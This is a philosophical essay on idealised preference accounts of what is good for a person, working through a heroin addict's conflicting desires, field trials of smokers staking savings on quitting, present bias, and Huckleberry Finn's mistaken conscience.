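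An idealising subjectivist also has a special difficulty with Watson's proposal. She wants to explain what is good for the addict by what he would want under better conditions. If only the wants that express his judgement of what is good count, she has used the idea of goodness to explain goodness. She can say that he judges by some independent standard, but then she is no longer a subjectivist. So although Watson explains very well why the addict's wish to be clean seems more important than his craving, she may not be able to use his explanation.

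Bratman tried to find the authority in planning instead. Some of a person's policies concern what she will treat as a reason when she deliberates. The unwilling addict might have a policy of giving his craving no weight, so that even when he feels it, he doesn't treat it as a reason to go out. Bratman thinks such policies represent where a person stands because they connect what she decides now with what she decided last month and what she will do next year. Such connections are much of what makes her one agent over time. A policy can provide them without support from a higher-order desire. Bratman adds a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction condition, under which the policy must not conflict with her other policies of the same sort.

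Bratman's account answers the regress better than decisive commitment does, because it explains what the privileged attitude does. It also separates Sandra's craving from her resolve more convincingly. The craving comes and goes, whereas the resolve may explain why she has moved to another district and no longer answers certain calls. But a policy can organise a life badly. The willing addict may have consistently chosen his job, flat and friends to suit the drug. Bratman's account explains why his policy speaks for him, but it gives little reason to think that he would be better off following it.

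### Lewis's theory of value

Lewis's account combines the second-order desire with an improvement in the person's condition. He says that valuing something is desiring to desire it, not judging or believing it to be valuable. The unwilling addict desires his high but doesn't value it, because he doesn't desire to desire it. He may value an ordinary sober evening that he feels no desire for, as long as he wishes he desired it.

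But people can value things foolishly, so Lewis defines a value by what we would value under ideal conditions. These conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning a vivid grasp of what it would be like. A person can lack this while knowing plenty of facts. Someone may know the chemistry of heroin and the death rate among users but have no idea what the high or the withdrawal is like.

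Lewis thereby combines endorsement with idealisation. He follows Frankfurt in picking out the second-order desire, and adds that imaginative acquaintance improves it. This weakens the regress somewhat, because the second-order desire no longer needs a third-order desire to support it. On Lewis's definition, a third-order desire is a wish to value something, and people do have such wishes. A man might want to value opera, that is, to wish he enjoyed it, without yet valuing it. This explains why valuing is a second-order desire, but not why values should depend on what we would desire to desire rather than on what we would simply desire.

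The hardest case for the theory is one in which acquaintance changes the second-order desire. A man who has never touched heroin might be glad not to want it, then come to imagine the high perfectly and wish that he wanted it. If the rest of us would react the same way, the high seems to be a value on Lewis's definition.

Part of the answer is that he has imagined too little. He should also imagine the tenth year of using, including the mornings, and what it would be like to live with him. If he does, he will probably be glad again not to have the craving. He will still think the pleasure itself has some value, but this is not very surprising, since people who use drugs often value the pleasure without valuing the life that comes with it.

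A harder problem is that drugs can change desires without teaching anyone anything. If the man could become fully acquainted with the high only by taking heroin, he might end up wanting to want it because the drug had changed his brain. An idealiser can try to separate the two influences by asking whether he would keep the new desire if he remembered exactly what the high was like but the chemical effects had gone. If so, he seems to have learned something from the experience. Otherwise the drug has altered him, and the change deserves no more authority than one caused by a blow to the head. But this test relies on Sobel's argument that idealisation should improve a person's forecast, a requirement that Lewis's brief definition doesn't include.

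The unwilling addict knows the drug far better than most people who pity him, but after fifteen years he may have little idea what a sober life would be like and picture it as one long withdrawal. Full acquaintance with both lives would then mostly teach him about sobriety. It might strengthen his wish to be rid of the craving, or he might discover that he would find the sober life he had wished for unbearably dull.

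Lewis's theory makes values depend on our psychology. He denied that different things would have been values if we had had different dispositions, but admitted that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. Values also depend on who "we" are. A group consisting only of willing addicts might keep their second-order desires under full acquaintance, and if they were speaking for people like themselves, it would be hard to tell them that they were wrong about value.

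Michael Smith, whose paper opened the 1989 symposium where Lewis presented his theory, was unsure whether the theory linked values to motivation in the right way. Someone can believe that sobriety is a value while neither desiring it nor desiring to desire it. Smith would call her irrational, but Lewis thought it would not help to count a disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Lewis's caution fits the addict better, because a man worn out by addiction may believe that sobriety would be good and feel nothing about it. But it gives Lewis less of an answer to someone who asks why he should care what he would want to want.

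### What to idealise in Sandra's case

Suppose that Sandra, in Knobe's original version, can have a dose of heroin tonight. A theorist might idealise her craving, her wish to be rid of it, or Sandra as a whole, and these three approaches would not always give the same advice.

Improving the craving gives the most permissive verdict. If Sandra learned that the dose contained something that would kill her, she would presumably want a different dose. If the dose were pure and correctly measured, information might not weaken the craving at all, since the craving has a physical cause and she has pictured the consequences many times. A clean dose would then be good for her, at least as far as this desire goes. If the craving is mainly for relief from withdrawal, methadone, a medicine that prevents withdrawal without giving much of a high, might satisfy the informed craving as well as heroin would.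 But the idealiser would still be correcting only the means and ignoring everything Sandra dislikes about being an addict.

If we idealise Sandra's wish to be rid of her craving, the result usually counts against giving her the clean dose. She doesn't object only to impurities, so purer heroin gives her nothing that she wants to want. But information could change this wish too. She may believe that she hasn't really stopped unless she stops all at once and without medicine. If she learned that people who abstain lose their tolerance, so that a relapse to the old dose can kill them, she might prefer to spend years on methadone. Or suppose that she is dying, takes an opioid for pain, and wants to be rid of her need for it because she is ashamed of being an addict. If she understood her illness and the drug better, she might stop minding the need. Her wish would then not support withdrawal,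 however sincerely she had expressed it.

If the idealiser improves Sandra as a whole, Sandra+ considers the pleasure, the craving, the wish, and everything else Sandra cares about. She also knows what will happen if Sandra tries to quit tonight. Like the adviser to Professor Procrastinate, she might recommend something less admirable than the best course open to Sandra. Even if Sandra's informed wish is still to be free of all craving, Sandra+ might advise her to stay on methadone indefinitely, because her need to look after her daughter and avoid another relapse outweighs that wish.

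Sandra+'s advice may depend on whether the idealiser keeps the craving. If she has it at full strength, she might weigh all the facts and still recommend the clean dose. An idealiser who removes it sides with the wish in advance, as with Nora's temper. Frankfurt offers a reason to remove it, which is that Sandra has disowned it. The reversed case makes this reason look weak, because the same procedure would remove the other Sandra's desire to stay clean.

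The results differ again for Frankfurt's other addicts. The willing addict craves the drug and endorses his craving, so only further information or an appeal to the other things he cares about could count against taking it. The wanton has no second-order volition for idealisation to improve. Lewis's theory can still apply to him, because it concerns what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and a wanton might begin to care which desires he acts on if he saw his life clearly.

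The best policy seems to be to idealise the whole person and weigh the second-order wish by the reasons behind it. Sandra's wish matters a great deal if it comes from what the addiction is doing to her daughter, and much less if it comes from a false belief about methadone. An idealiser can take this from Watson without accepting his account of value, since someone can have reasons for a wish even if those reasons ultimately depend on other things she wants. On this view, the wish does not automatically override the craving. It usually deserves more weight because it usually reflects more of her life, but people can endorse the wrong thing, as Huckleberry Finn did when he thought he ought to turn in a runaway slave.

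### Whether the wish is real

All this assumes that Sandra wants to stop wanting heroin, but she might only believe that she ought to want this. Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A man may know that etiquette requires him to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and not care. Sandra may likewise know that a decent person in her position would want to stop wanting heroin. If a counsellor asks her what she wants, she may give the answer she thinks she should, and she needn't be lying.

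Feeling guilty about a desire doesn't show that a person thinks, on reflection, that acting on it would be bad. Watson describes people who grew up thinking that divorce is always wrong, and who recoil from it even though they see no justification for staying married. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about wanting one, but on reflection they don't think it would be bad. Sandra's disgust at her craving could likewise be a product of her upbringing rather than her considered judgment. Timing matters too, because a desire can temporarily alter what a person is inclined to judge good. When her craving is strongest, she may think that another hit is worth it, and regret the thought by morning.

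Sandra's continued use doesn't settle whether she wants to stop, either. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan writes from his own experience that he sincerely wanted not to use, told his family and his doctors so, and used again and again. His actions don't show that he lacked the desire, since people can fail to act on a real desire. Watson does think that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value when it mattered, this would count against her having it. It therefore helps to look at occasions when acting on the wish to stop would be fairly easy. If the craving faded for a week, Sandra might be relieved, or she might feel uneasy and go looking for it. If a pill could remove the craving, she might take it or keep finding reasons to wait. Smokers who stake their own money on quitting provide evidence of this sort, though a person may also accept such an offer because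 she thinks she should.

Sometimes there may be no hidden fact about what an addict really wants. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, note that many scholars think valuing something involves having various dispositions, and Sandra's may conflict. She might welcome the pill but dread the empty evenings, and defend heroin to her sister while warning her daughter against it. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* argues that what a person desires is partly indeterminate, and that her conception of herself can be partly self-fulfilling. If Sandra comes to see herself as someone who wants to be free of heroin, she may start to act and feel more like such a person. A counsellor who asks whether she really wants to lose the craving may therefore help to decide the answer.

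## Smokers who stake money on quitting

In 2006 and 2007 a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao sent staff into the streets to find smokers and offer them a savings account. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. The smoker was then due to take a urine test for nicotine. He got his money back if he passed, but if he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave all of it to charity.

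Giné, Karlan and Zinman designed the account, and their paper *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010) describes a trial of whether smokers would sign such a contract and whether it would help them to quit. The results bear on the doubt that Sandra really wants to lose her craving. People can tell a counsellor they want to stop without risking any money, but these smokers had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and the staff encouraged them to add their cigarette money every week.

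The trial covered 2,000 adult smokers. The bank's staff offered the account to 781 of them, chosen at random, and gave another 603 a wallet-sized picture of what smoking does, such as a blackened lung. The remaining 616 got only the leaflets that everyone received. Most account offers included a weekly visit from a collector.

Eighty-three people signed, about 11 per cent of those who had the chance. Over the six months, the average client paid in about 550 pesos, roughly what he would have spent on cigarettes. Twenty-nine of the 83 passed the test and the other 54 lost their money.

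People who sign are probably keener to quit than people who don't, so Giné and colleagues compared everyone who received the offer, including those who refused it, with everyone in the control group. The offer raised the chance of passing the six-month test by 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points. That test was easy to cheat, because clients knew the date weeks ahead and could pass after a few days without a cigarette. At twelve months, staff tested people with a day or two's notice and no deposits at stake, and the difference was still 3.4 to 5.7 points. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed, depending on what one assumes about the many people who never took the test.

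The offer seems to have increased quitting by about a third, though the estimates are only just statistically significant and the trial can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the weekly visits. Only 14 of the 29 clients who passed at six months passed again at twelve. One woman who relapsed worked in a go-go bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, which she had resisted while her savings were at risk.

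The pictures had no significant effect. Looking at a picture whenever a craving comes is a simple version of Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, but the cards were a poor test of his idea, because a year later only 6 per cent of people were using theirs to help them avoid smoking. The difference between the card group and the account group could also be due to chance.

Paying people to quit may help more of them than asking for a deposit. In a 2015 American trial, Scott Halpern and colleagues compared rewards with schemes that required smokers to put down some of their own money. Far more people accepted the rewards, and the rewards produced more quitters overall, although deposits seemed to work better among people who would have accepted either. A Cochrane review of 33 studies, which *Vaping cessation interventions* cites, found strong evidence that incentives increase long-term quitting.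 The same article describes a 2024 trial with 320 poorer smokers in which adding payments to counselling and medication made no significant difference at 26 weeks. But rewards are weaker evidence than deposits of what smokers endorse, since someone who is happy to smoke might still stop for a while if paid enough.

### How a plan reverses

Economists usually explain the demand for such contracts by present bias. Suppose that a cigarette gives a smoker 6 units of pleasure now and does him 9 units of harm later, mostly to his health, and that he multiplies anything that isn't immediate by 0.6. On Monday he thinks about whether to smoke on Tuesday. Both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so he weighs 3.6 against 5.4 and decides not to. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate but the harm is still in the future, so he weighs 6 against 5.4 and smokes.

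He smokes on Tuesday even though he has learned nothing overnight and cares no less about his health, and as he smokes he still plans to refuse Wednesday's cigarette. By contrast, a man who has no present bias but puts the harm from smoking at only 5 plans to smoke, does so, and has no use for a contract that would punish him for it.

Economists call a present-biased person sophisticated if he foresees the reversal and naive if he doesn't. On Monday the naive smoker expects he will weigh 6 against the full 9 when the time comes, so he sees no need for help. The sophisticated smoker knows he will give in, and might agree to forfeit something later if he does. A stake of slightly more than 1 is enough, because it raises the later cost above 10, and 0.6 times that is more than 6.

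Many people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the smoker expects to multiply later effects by 0.65. He then expects to weigh 6 in favour of smoking against 5.85, and thinks a stake of 0.25 will tip the balance. On Tuesday he multiplies by 0.6 as usual, so the later effects, including the loss of the stake, count for only 5.55. He smokes, loses the stake and ends up worse off than if he had never signed.

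John (2018) found savers who seem to have made this mistake in *When Commitment Fails*. She worked with another bank on Mindanao, whose staff helped people plan for a coming expense such as school fees or house repairs. A randomly chosen half could turn the plan into a contract with fixed instalments and a penalty for falling three behind. They set the penalty themselves, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos. Of the 423 people offered the contract, 114 signed, and about 80 per cent of them chose the lowest penalty allowed. Sixty-three of the 114 defaulted and lost about a day's wage.

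Of the 63, 35 stopped paying immediately after the opening deposit. Some may have been unlucky, but people later reported emergencies such as illness and flood damage at a rate of about 3 per cent a week, which is too low to explain so many early defaults. John thinks it more likely that the savers underestimated the penalty they would need. Data-entry workers in another study she reviews did much better. They chose contracts that would halve their day's pay if they missed a target, set themselves cautious targets, and met them 97 per cent of the time.

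John also tried to measure how well people knew their own weakness. She asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant evenings to use within two years, and compared how many they would ideally use in the first year with how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those who reported little temptation were more likely to sign. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to sign, and the few who did chose larger penalties. This fits the model, but the evidence comes from a small number of present-biased people.

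The contract still raised savings by an average of 429 pesos compared with the control group, and two thirds of those who completed their plans asked for another. An ideal adviser would therefore recommend the contract to savers who would complete it, but tell those who would default to choose a larger penalty or not to sign, just as an actualist tells Professor Procrastinate to decline the review.

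The adviser can correct the naive smoker by giving him information, because naivety is a false belief about what he will do. But the sophisticated smoker, like the angry squash player, already has a perfect forecast. He may know exactly how much the cigarette will harm him and still multiply that harm by 0.6, so information alone doesn't favour Monday's plan.

### Whether the planner is right

Behavioural welfare economists, who try to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent, usually side with the planner. John, for example, follows a convention of judging a person's welfare from a time before any of the pleasures or harms arrive. From that point, the cigarette's harm of 9 outweighs its pleasure of 6, even after both are scaled down by the same factor. John says the convention's advantage is that it favours no particular period, but a man who cares more about tonight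 than about next year may not want them treated equally.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, justify it in a way that is closer to an idealised preference account. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this sort of correction "preference purification". A smoker whose preferences were purified in this way would refuse the cigarette, because the correction includes complete self-control.

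Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this reasoning treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, and the shell distorts its choices through inattention, bad arithmetic and weakness of will. But economists who reason this way explain only the distortions in psychological terms. They don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent, and Infante and colleagues argue that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

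One possible reply is that the inner rational agent might be the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking probably evolved later, to support the automatic kind, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

They illustrate the difficulty with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also perfect reasoning, information and self-control. He may know everything about how the cake tastes and what it does to the body and still find neither option better than the other, all things considered. If so, he makes no mistake in taking whichever is in front. Even if rationality required him to settle on one, he could choose arbitrarily, and his choice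 would not reveal a preference that Joe had all along.

This is a serious objection to purifying every inconsistent choice, but it applies less to smokers than to most other cases. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with a far-sighted system and an automatic one may be a reasonable way to represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Unlike Joe, who has never taken a side between cake and fruit, a smoker who deposits his cigarette money has sided against smoking. He did so in the street, with his ordinary mind, so we can identify his preference without imagining a perfectly rational agent inside him.

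People aren't always at their best when they plan ahead. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than just after lunch. All these choices were plans, but they varied with how the workers felt when they made them. A smoker who stakes money on quitting just after watching a relative die of lung cancer may likewise be making a promise that he wouldn't make on an ordinary day.

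*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a more cautious criterion. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This criterion never overrules a choice that someone consistently makes, and it doesn't require guessing at their underlying objectives. But it gives the present-biased smoker no advice about whether to smoke, which is the choice he finds difficult. He chooses not to smoke on Monday and to smoke on Tuesday, so neither option counts as better than the other.

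Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, in which an economist discards choices that a person made while unable to attend to information, process it properly or carry out his intentions. If Tuesday's craving counts as such an impairment, only Monday's refusal remains. But the economist needs evidence of the impairment other than the broken plan. Otherwise the economist is assuming that the planner was right. He could show, for instance, that cravings make people misjudge how harmful a cigarette is, but the smoker in the example makes no such misjudgement.

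In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Lukas Beck (2023) defends purification in a different way. He distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together). Beck argues that economists can use structural rationality to explain the idea behind purification without supposing an inner agent who does the reasoning.

This seems to answer the complaint about psychology, since people can recognise that their attitudes conflict without having a flawless reasoner inside them. But it doesn't show that the planner's preference should prevail. The smoker could make his attitudes consistent by refusing the cigarette on Tuesday, or by admitting on Monday that he will smoke it and no longer objecting. Coherence didn't settle whether Nora should be frank or gentle either.

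A better argument for the planner is that the smoker wants Tuesday's cigarette only on Tuesday. He opposed it on Sunday and Monday, and even while he smokes it he opposes the next one. So the refusal reflects more of his life than the urge does, as in Sandra's case. This isn't conclusive, because a person can hold a foolish plan for years. A man might plan to refuse himself every pleasure because his parents taught him that pleasure is wicked, and lapsing on Tuesday might be more sensible than keeping to his plan.

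### What signing and refusing show

A smoker who signs such a contract gives some evidence that he endorses his long-term plan to quit, since a smoker without present bias would usually have no reason to risk his own money this way. In Frankfurt's terms, he is staking money to make his desire to quit the one that moves him. He expects to crave cigarettes, not to change his mind about what matters.

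A signature alone is weak evidence, though. Ninety per cent of the clients opened the account with the minimum, and some had other motives. One man signed up because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine. He quit, but thought he would have stopped eventually anyway. Others may have signed to please the person in front of them. The later deposits are stronger evidence, since clients could stop making them at any time. Those who passed the six-month test had made about 21 deposits on average, compared with about seven for those who failed.

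The number of deposits can't measure how sincerely someone wants to quit. A client who stopped making deposits after three weeks might have lost interest, or he might have started smoking again and seen no point in losing more money. Giné and colleagues note that several clients who failed had at least spent less on cigarettes.

The 698 people who turned the account down are harder to interpret. Before they heard about it, 72 per cent had said they wanted to stop smoking at some time in their lives, and 48 per cent had said they would quit within six months. Hardly any can have quit because of the account, and in the largest wave of the trial they were about as likely as the control group to pass the test at twelve months.

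Perhaps most of them didn't care very much about quitting. Only 16 per cent said they wanted to stop now, and it is easy to endorse quitting at some unspecified date. A person may also sincerely think smoking is bad for him and still find it worthwhile. If his informed preference would be to keep smoking, an idealiser has no reason to treat his refusal as a failure.

Overconfidence probably also explains some refusals, since a naive smoker who expects to quit on his own sees no benefit in risking his savings. But confidence alone didn't keep people away, because 74 per cent of those who signed had predicted that they would quit within six months. The signers may have been confident but partly aware that they would need help. They were also more likely than the others to say that they avoided situations that made them want to smoke.

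Other smokers may have refused because they correctly expected to fail and lose their deposits. If a man has failed to quit five times and is right that he would fail again, an adviser who wanted the best for him might tell him to keep his money and try something else, even though he longs to stop. John's strongly tempted savers seem to have stayed away for this sort of reason.

Practical obstacles also affected whether smokers signed. About 12 per cent signed when the bank offered to collect the deposits, but only 4 per cent did when they had to take the money to a branch themselves. Smokers who did not sign may therefore still have endorsed quitting. Some may also have distrusted the bank or had no money to spare.

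Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing the offer. In *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) studied 311 smokers in Connecticut who were on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. They paid some of the smokers for quitting and let them stake those earnings on staying off cigarettes. A smoker therefore didn't need savings to sign the contract, but he might still refuse because he didn't care enough, thought he could manage without it, or feared losing what he had just earned.

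## Huckleberry Finn and the mistaken conscience

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy of thirteen or fourteen, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. They think they are close to Cairo, in the free state of Illinois, and Jim begins to talk about his plans. He will save up to buy his wife and then their two children, and if the children's owner won't sell, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is horrified. He thinks he is helping to rob both the children's owner and Miss Watson, who owns Jim, though neither ever did him any harm. He resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather".

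As Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck paddles on more slowly, feeling sick. Two armed men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, so he says the man is white, then gets rid of the two men by letting them conclude that his father is on board with smallpox. He goes back to the raft sure that he has done wrong out of weakness.

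Unlike the smokers who staked their savings on quitting, Huck seems wiser in what he does than in what he endorses. His is the best-known example of inverse akrasia, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks a person's considered judgement should have authority over her feelings.

### Sympathy against principle

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett 1974) treats the episode as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality. Bennett uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, and he insists that it is only a feeling, not a judgement about what to do. He points out that all of Huck's reasons, which Huck can explain at length, favour turning Jim in. Huck never tells himself that friendship matters more than property, or that nobody can own a man, and just fails to do what he thinks is right.

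Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps as head of the SS. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having seen hundreds of corpses and "remained decent fellows". He wanted his men to go on killing without losing their pity, because he thought losing it would make them brutes. He called the killing a great burden, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division within him. Himmler had obvious motives for flattering himself in this way, but the example only requires that someone could feel such pity and still act against it, with the strength of will that Huck thinks he lacks.

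Bennett thinks principles should sometimes override feelings. A mother who keeps her sick child away from the doctor because the child is screaming doesn't help him. Bennett also thinks a soldier fighting the Nazis would have been right not to let the horrors he saw turn him into a pacifist. Principles can also guide people when they are too angry or depressed to feel much sympathy. Huck overlooks this when he decides, back on the raft, to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. He could instead have revised his principles in the light of his sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen gave up his belief in the glory of dying for one's country after what he saw in the First World War. This is sensible advice, but Bennett offers no rule for deciding whether to revise the principle or override the feeling.

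### Whether Huck deserves credit

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, objects that on Bennett's reading, Huck is a racist boy who does something good by accident. In her view, people deserve praise for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they recognise them as such. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, gets no credit. Nor does Ron, Arpaly's invented extremist, who would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish and he thinks it wrong to kill a fellow Jew. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her. So a desire to do right isn't enough to earn praise, and Arpaly uses Huck to show that it isn't necessary either.

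As he travels with Jim, Arpaly's Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks like him, knows much the same things and shares his superstitions. He never reflects on this, but it changes how he behaves. At one point he finds himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable in a society that regarded slaves as less than human. When the armed men question him, he is reluctant to give Jim up largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. That is an excellent reason, though Huck thinks of it as cowardice. Arpaly compares him with people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Huck holds racist opinions but treats Jim better than those opinions would suggest.

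The same distinction applies to Nora on the evening she loses her temper and rings the school. The call was a lucky accident if she would have done anything to get out of the kitchen. But if her anger came from months of watching the boy try hard and get nowhere, she was responding to good evidence she had never put into words.

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) use inverse akrasia to argue against philosophers who, like Frankfurt, identify a person with what she endorses. If Huck were identified only with his conscience, the lie that saved Jim would hardly count as his own. They propose that praise should depend on how deep the attitudes behind an action are and how well they fit with the person's other deep attitudes. It isn't obvious that Huck deserves much praise by this standard, since his concern for Jim conflicts with what he has believed all his life.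 Arpaly answers that his racism is shallow and his concern for Jim is deep.

Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that the end of the novel makes this hard to believe. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from the cabin where he is held prisoner, but Huck lets Tom drag out the rescue for three weeks to make it more like an adventure story. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats that bite him. Huck is delighted with how well the candlestick worked. When Jim later gives up his best chance of freedom to stay with Tom, who has been shot, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside", treating him as an exception while still believing that black people in general are inferior.

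Clarke suggests that on the raft Huck may have felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves got. This would explain the lie to the slave hunters just as well as Arpaly's account does, but by her standard Huck would then deserve no praise for it. Clarke accepts that inverse akrasia can deserve credit. He objects mainly that we can't tell from an unspoken reluctance what someone is responding to. He also argues, against Bennett, that Huck's sympathies have already been shaped by the principles they are supposed to correct, since Huck feels sorry for the stranger who stands to lose Jim's children and not for the children.

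James Montmarquet holds that Huck deserves no praise for helping Jim unless he believes he should help him. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this claim. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* denies that Huck is akratic, and classes him with people whose moral character makes some actions impossible for them. This fits Huck's report that the words wouldn't come, but it fits less well with his skilful deception about smallpox, which suggests that he had decided what he wanted.

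### Whether obeying his conscience would have been more rational

In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly also says that when a person's best judgement is a bad one, following it can be significantly irrational, while acting against it would be only trivially so. If a man decides to sell his house because of a horoscope but can't bring himself to ring the estate agent, his failure to act is slightly irrational, but selling the house would have been much more so.

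The usual reply is that acting against one's own judgement is a rational failure however well it turns out. Davidson's principle of continence is that people should do what they judge best in light of all the reasons they have. As Tenenbaum explains, Davidson thought that breaking this principle is irrational because it involves a conflict between the two judgements he distinguished in his account of akrasia. Huck has this conflict whether or not Jim gets away. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), an early response to Bennett, observes that when sympathy overrides morality in Bennett's account, irrationality also overrides reason. A fully rational Huck would have changed his mind about slavery and gone back to the raft without feeling ashamed.

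Arpaly can agree with most of this. She grants that the akratic person is slightly irrational, and she can accept that Huck would have done better to change his mind. Her claim is about a Huck who doesn't change his mind and must act either on a bad judgement or against it. Whether her claim is true of him depends on how unreasonable his judgement was. Nearly everyone he knew would have agreed with it. But Clarke points out that Huck knew about abolitionists and free states, and that he already thought it wrong to separate families by selling slaves, so he had some grounds for doubt.

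A further difficulty is that nobody can use Arpaly's claim as advice. To follow it, Huck would have to know that his judgement was mistaken, and then he would no longer hold it. Good akrasia may feel just like the ordinary kind at the time, and a soldier deserting his friends might describe his feelings exactly as Huck does. At most, Huck could treat a strong and persistent reluctance as a sign that he may have missed something, and put off going ashore until he had thought about it. He would then be acting on a judgement again, although a less confident one.

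### What an idealised Huck would want

Helping Jim puts Huck at risk and may do Huck no good, so here we have to treat the idealised preference account as a theory of what he has reason to do. On this reading, his reasons depend on what Huck+, his idealised self, would want him to do on the river.

Defenders of the account can say that Huck's conscience depends on false beliefs. He has learned, for example, that black people suffer less than white people when separated from their families, and he is surprised to overhear Jim mourning for his wife and children. Huck+ would know how much Jim misses them, what happens to slaves on the plantations further south, and why a society that lived off slavery taught its children what it did. He would presumably want Huck to lie to the armed men and to stop blaming himself for it.

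Clarke's reading suggests an objection, since the real Huck got to know Jim well and concluded only that Jim was an exception. But Huck+ would know every other slave as well as he knows Jim, and he could hardly think they were all exceptions.

None of these facts, however, contradicts the principle that lawful property should go back to its owner. If Huck accepts the principle only because he thinks slaves don't feel much, the facts will undermine it. If he thinks property should be returned however much suffering this causes, Huck+ could know all about Jim's suffering and still want Jim returned. Most readers feel sure that Huck+ would side with Jim because they imagine the information stirring his sympathy. Brandt's method of picturing the facts vividly and repeatedly encourages this, since a vivid picture of Jim in chains will affect a boy's pity more than his views on property. But vividness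 doesn't always improve a decision. The mother at the doctor's wouldn't decide better if she listened more closely to the screaming. An idealiser who lets Huck's pity respond to the facts, but doesn't let Huck discount that pity on principle, has favoured sympathy from the start.

Appealing to coherence, as Michael Smith does, could make matters worse. Huck's pity for Jim fits with very little of what he says he believes, so he could become more coherent by getting rid of it. Bennett's example of someone who seems to have had no such conflict is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards. Edwards taught that sinners deserve to be tortured for ever, and that the saved will enjoy the sight and feel no pity, because pity for people whom God doesn't pity would be out of place. His attitudes fit together better than Huck's do, but few people would want Huck to become more coherent in that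 way.

The defenders' best answer is that cruel principles usually depend on factual beliefs. People who defended slavery usually claimed that slaves were unfit for freedom or better off without it, which suggests that they also thought the principle needed factual support. Himmler's policies depended on absurd beliefs about race. Accurate information would therefore correct many bad consciences, even if idealisation gave no special weight to sympathy. It would not correct a man who held a cruel principle for its own sake and had no false beliefs. An idealising subjectivist must either accept that he has reason to act on it or say that his idealised self would be more sympathetic. As with the angry squash player, she can't defend the second answer by saying that greater sympathy would improve his forecast.

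### Where observers find the true self

Some readers may be confident about Huck+ because they think the boy who couldn't betray Jim is the real Huck. Experiments suggest that judgements about who someone really is depend heavily on what the observer approves of.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told people about characters whose behaviour had changed, and asked whether the new behaviour came from the character's true self. Lee and Feldman (2025), who repeated two of the three studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, report that the first study had 130 participants and compared changes for the better, changes for the worse and neutral changes in characters such as a deadbeat father. Participants could attribute the new behaviour to the true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), to a surface self made up of things learned from society or other people,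 or to neither, and they also answered on a nine-point scale. They were much more likely to see the true self in changes for the better. The kind of change accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the multiple-choice answers and 33 per cent on the scale.

The second study asked 201 self-described liberals and conservatives to rate how much changes towards liberal or conservative values reflected a person's true self. Each group saw more of the true self in changes towards its own values than the other group did. The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

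The third study described an evangelical Christian man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Knobe had already discussed a real man like this, Mark Pierpont, in an article quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011). In the study, liberals tended to find the man's true self in his attraction, while conservatives were more inclined to find it in his belief, according to De Freitas and colleagues in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*. Newman and colleagues also varied which of the two attitudes was a belief and which was a feeling, and the pattern stayed the same. So people don't seem to think that the true self always consists of feelings, or always of considered beliefs.

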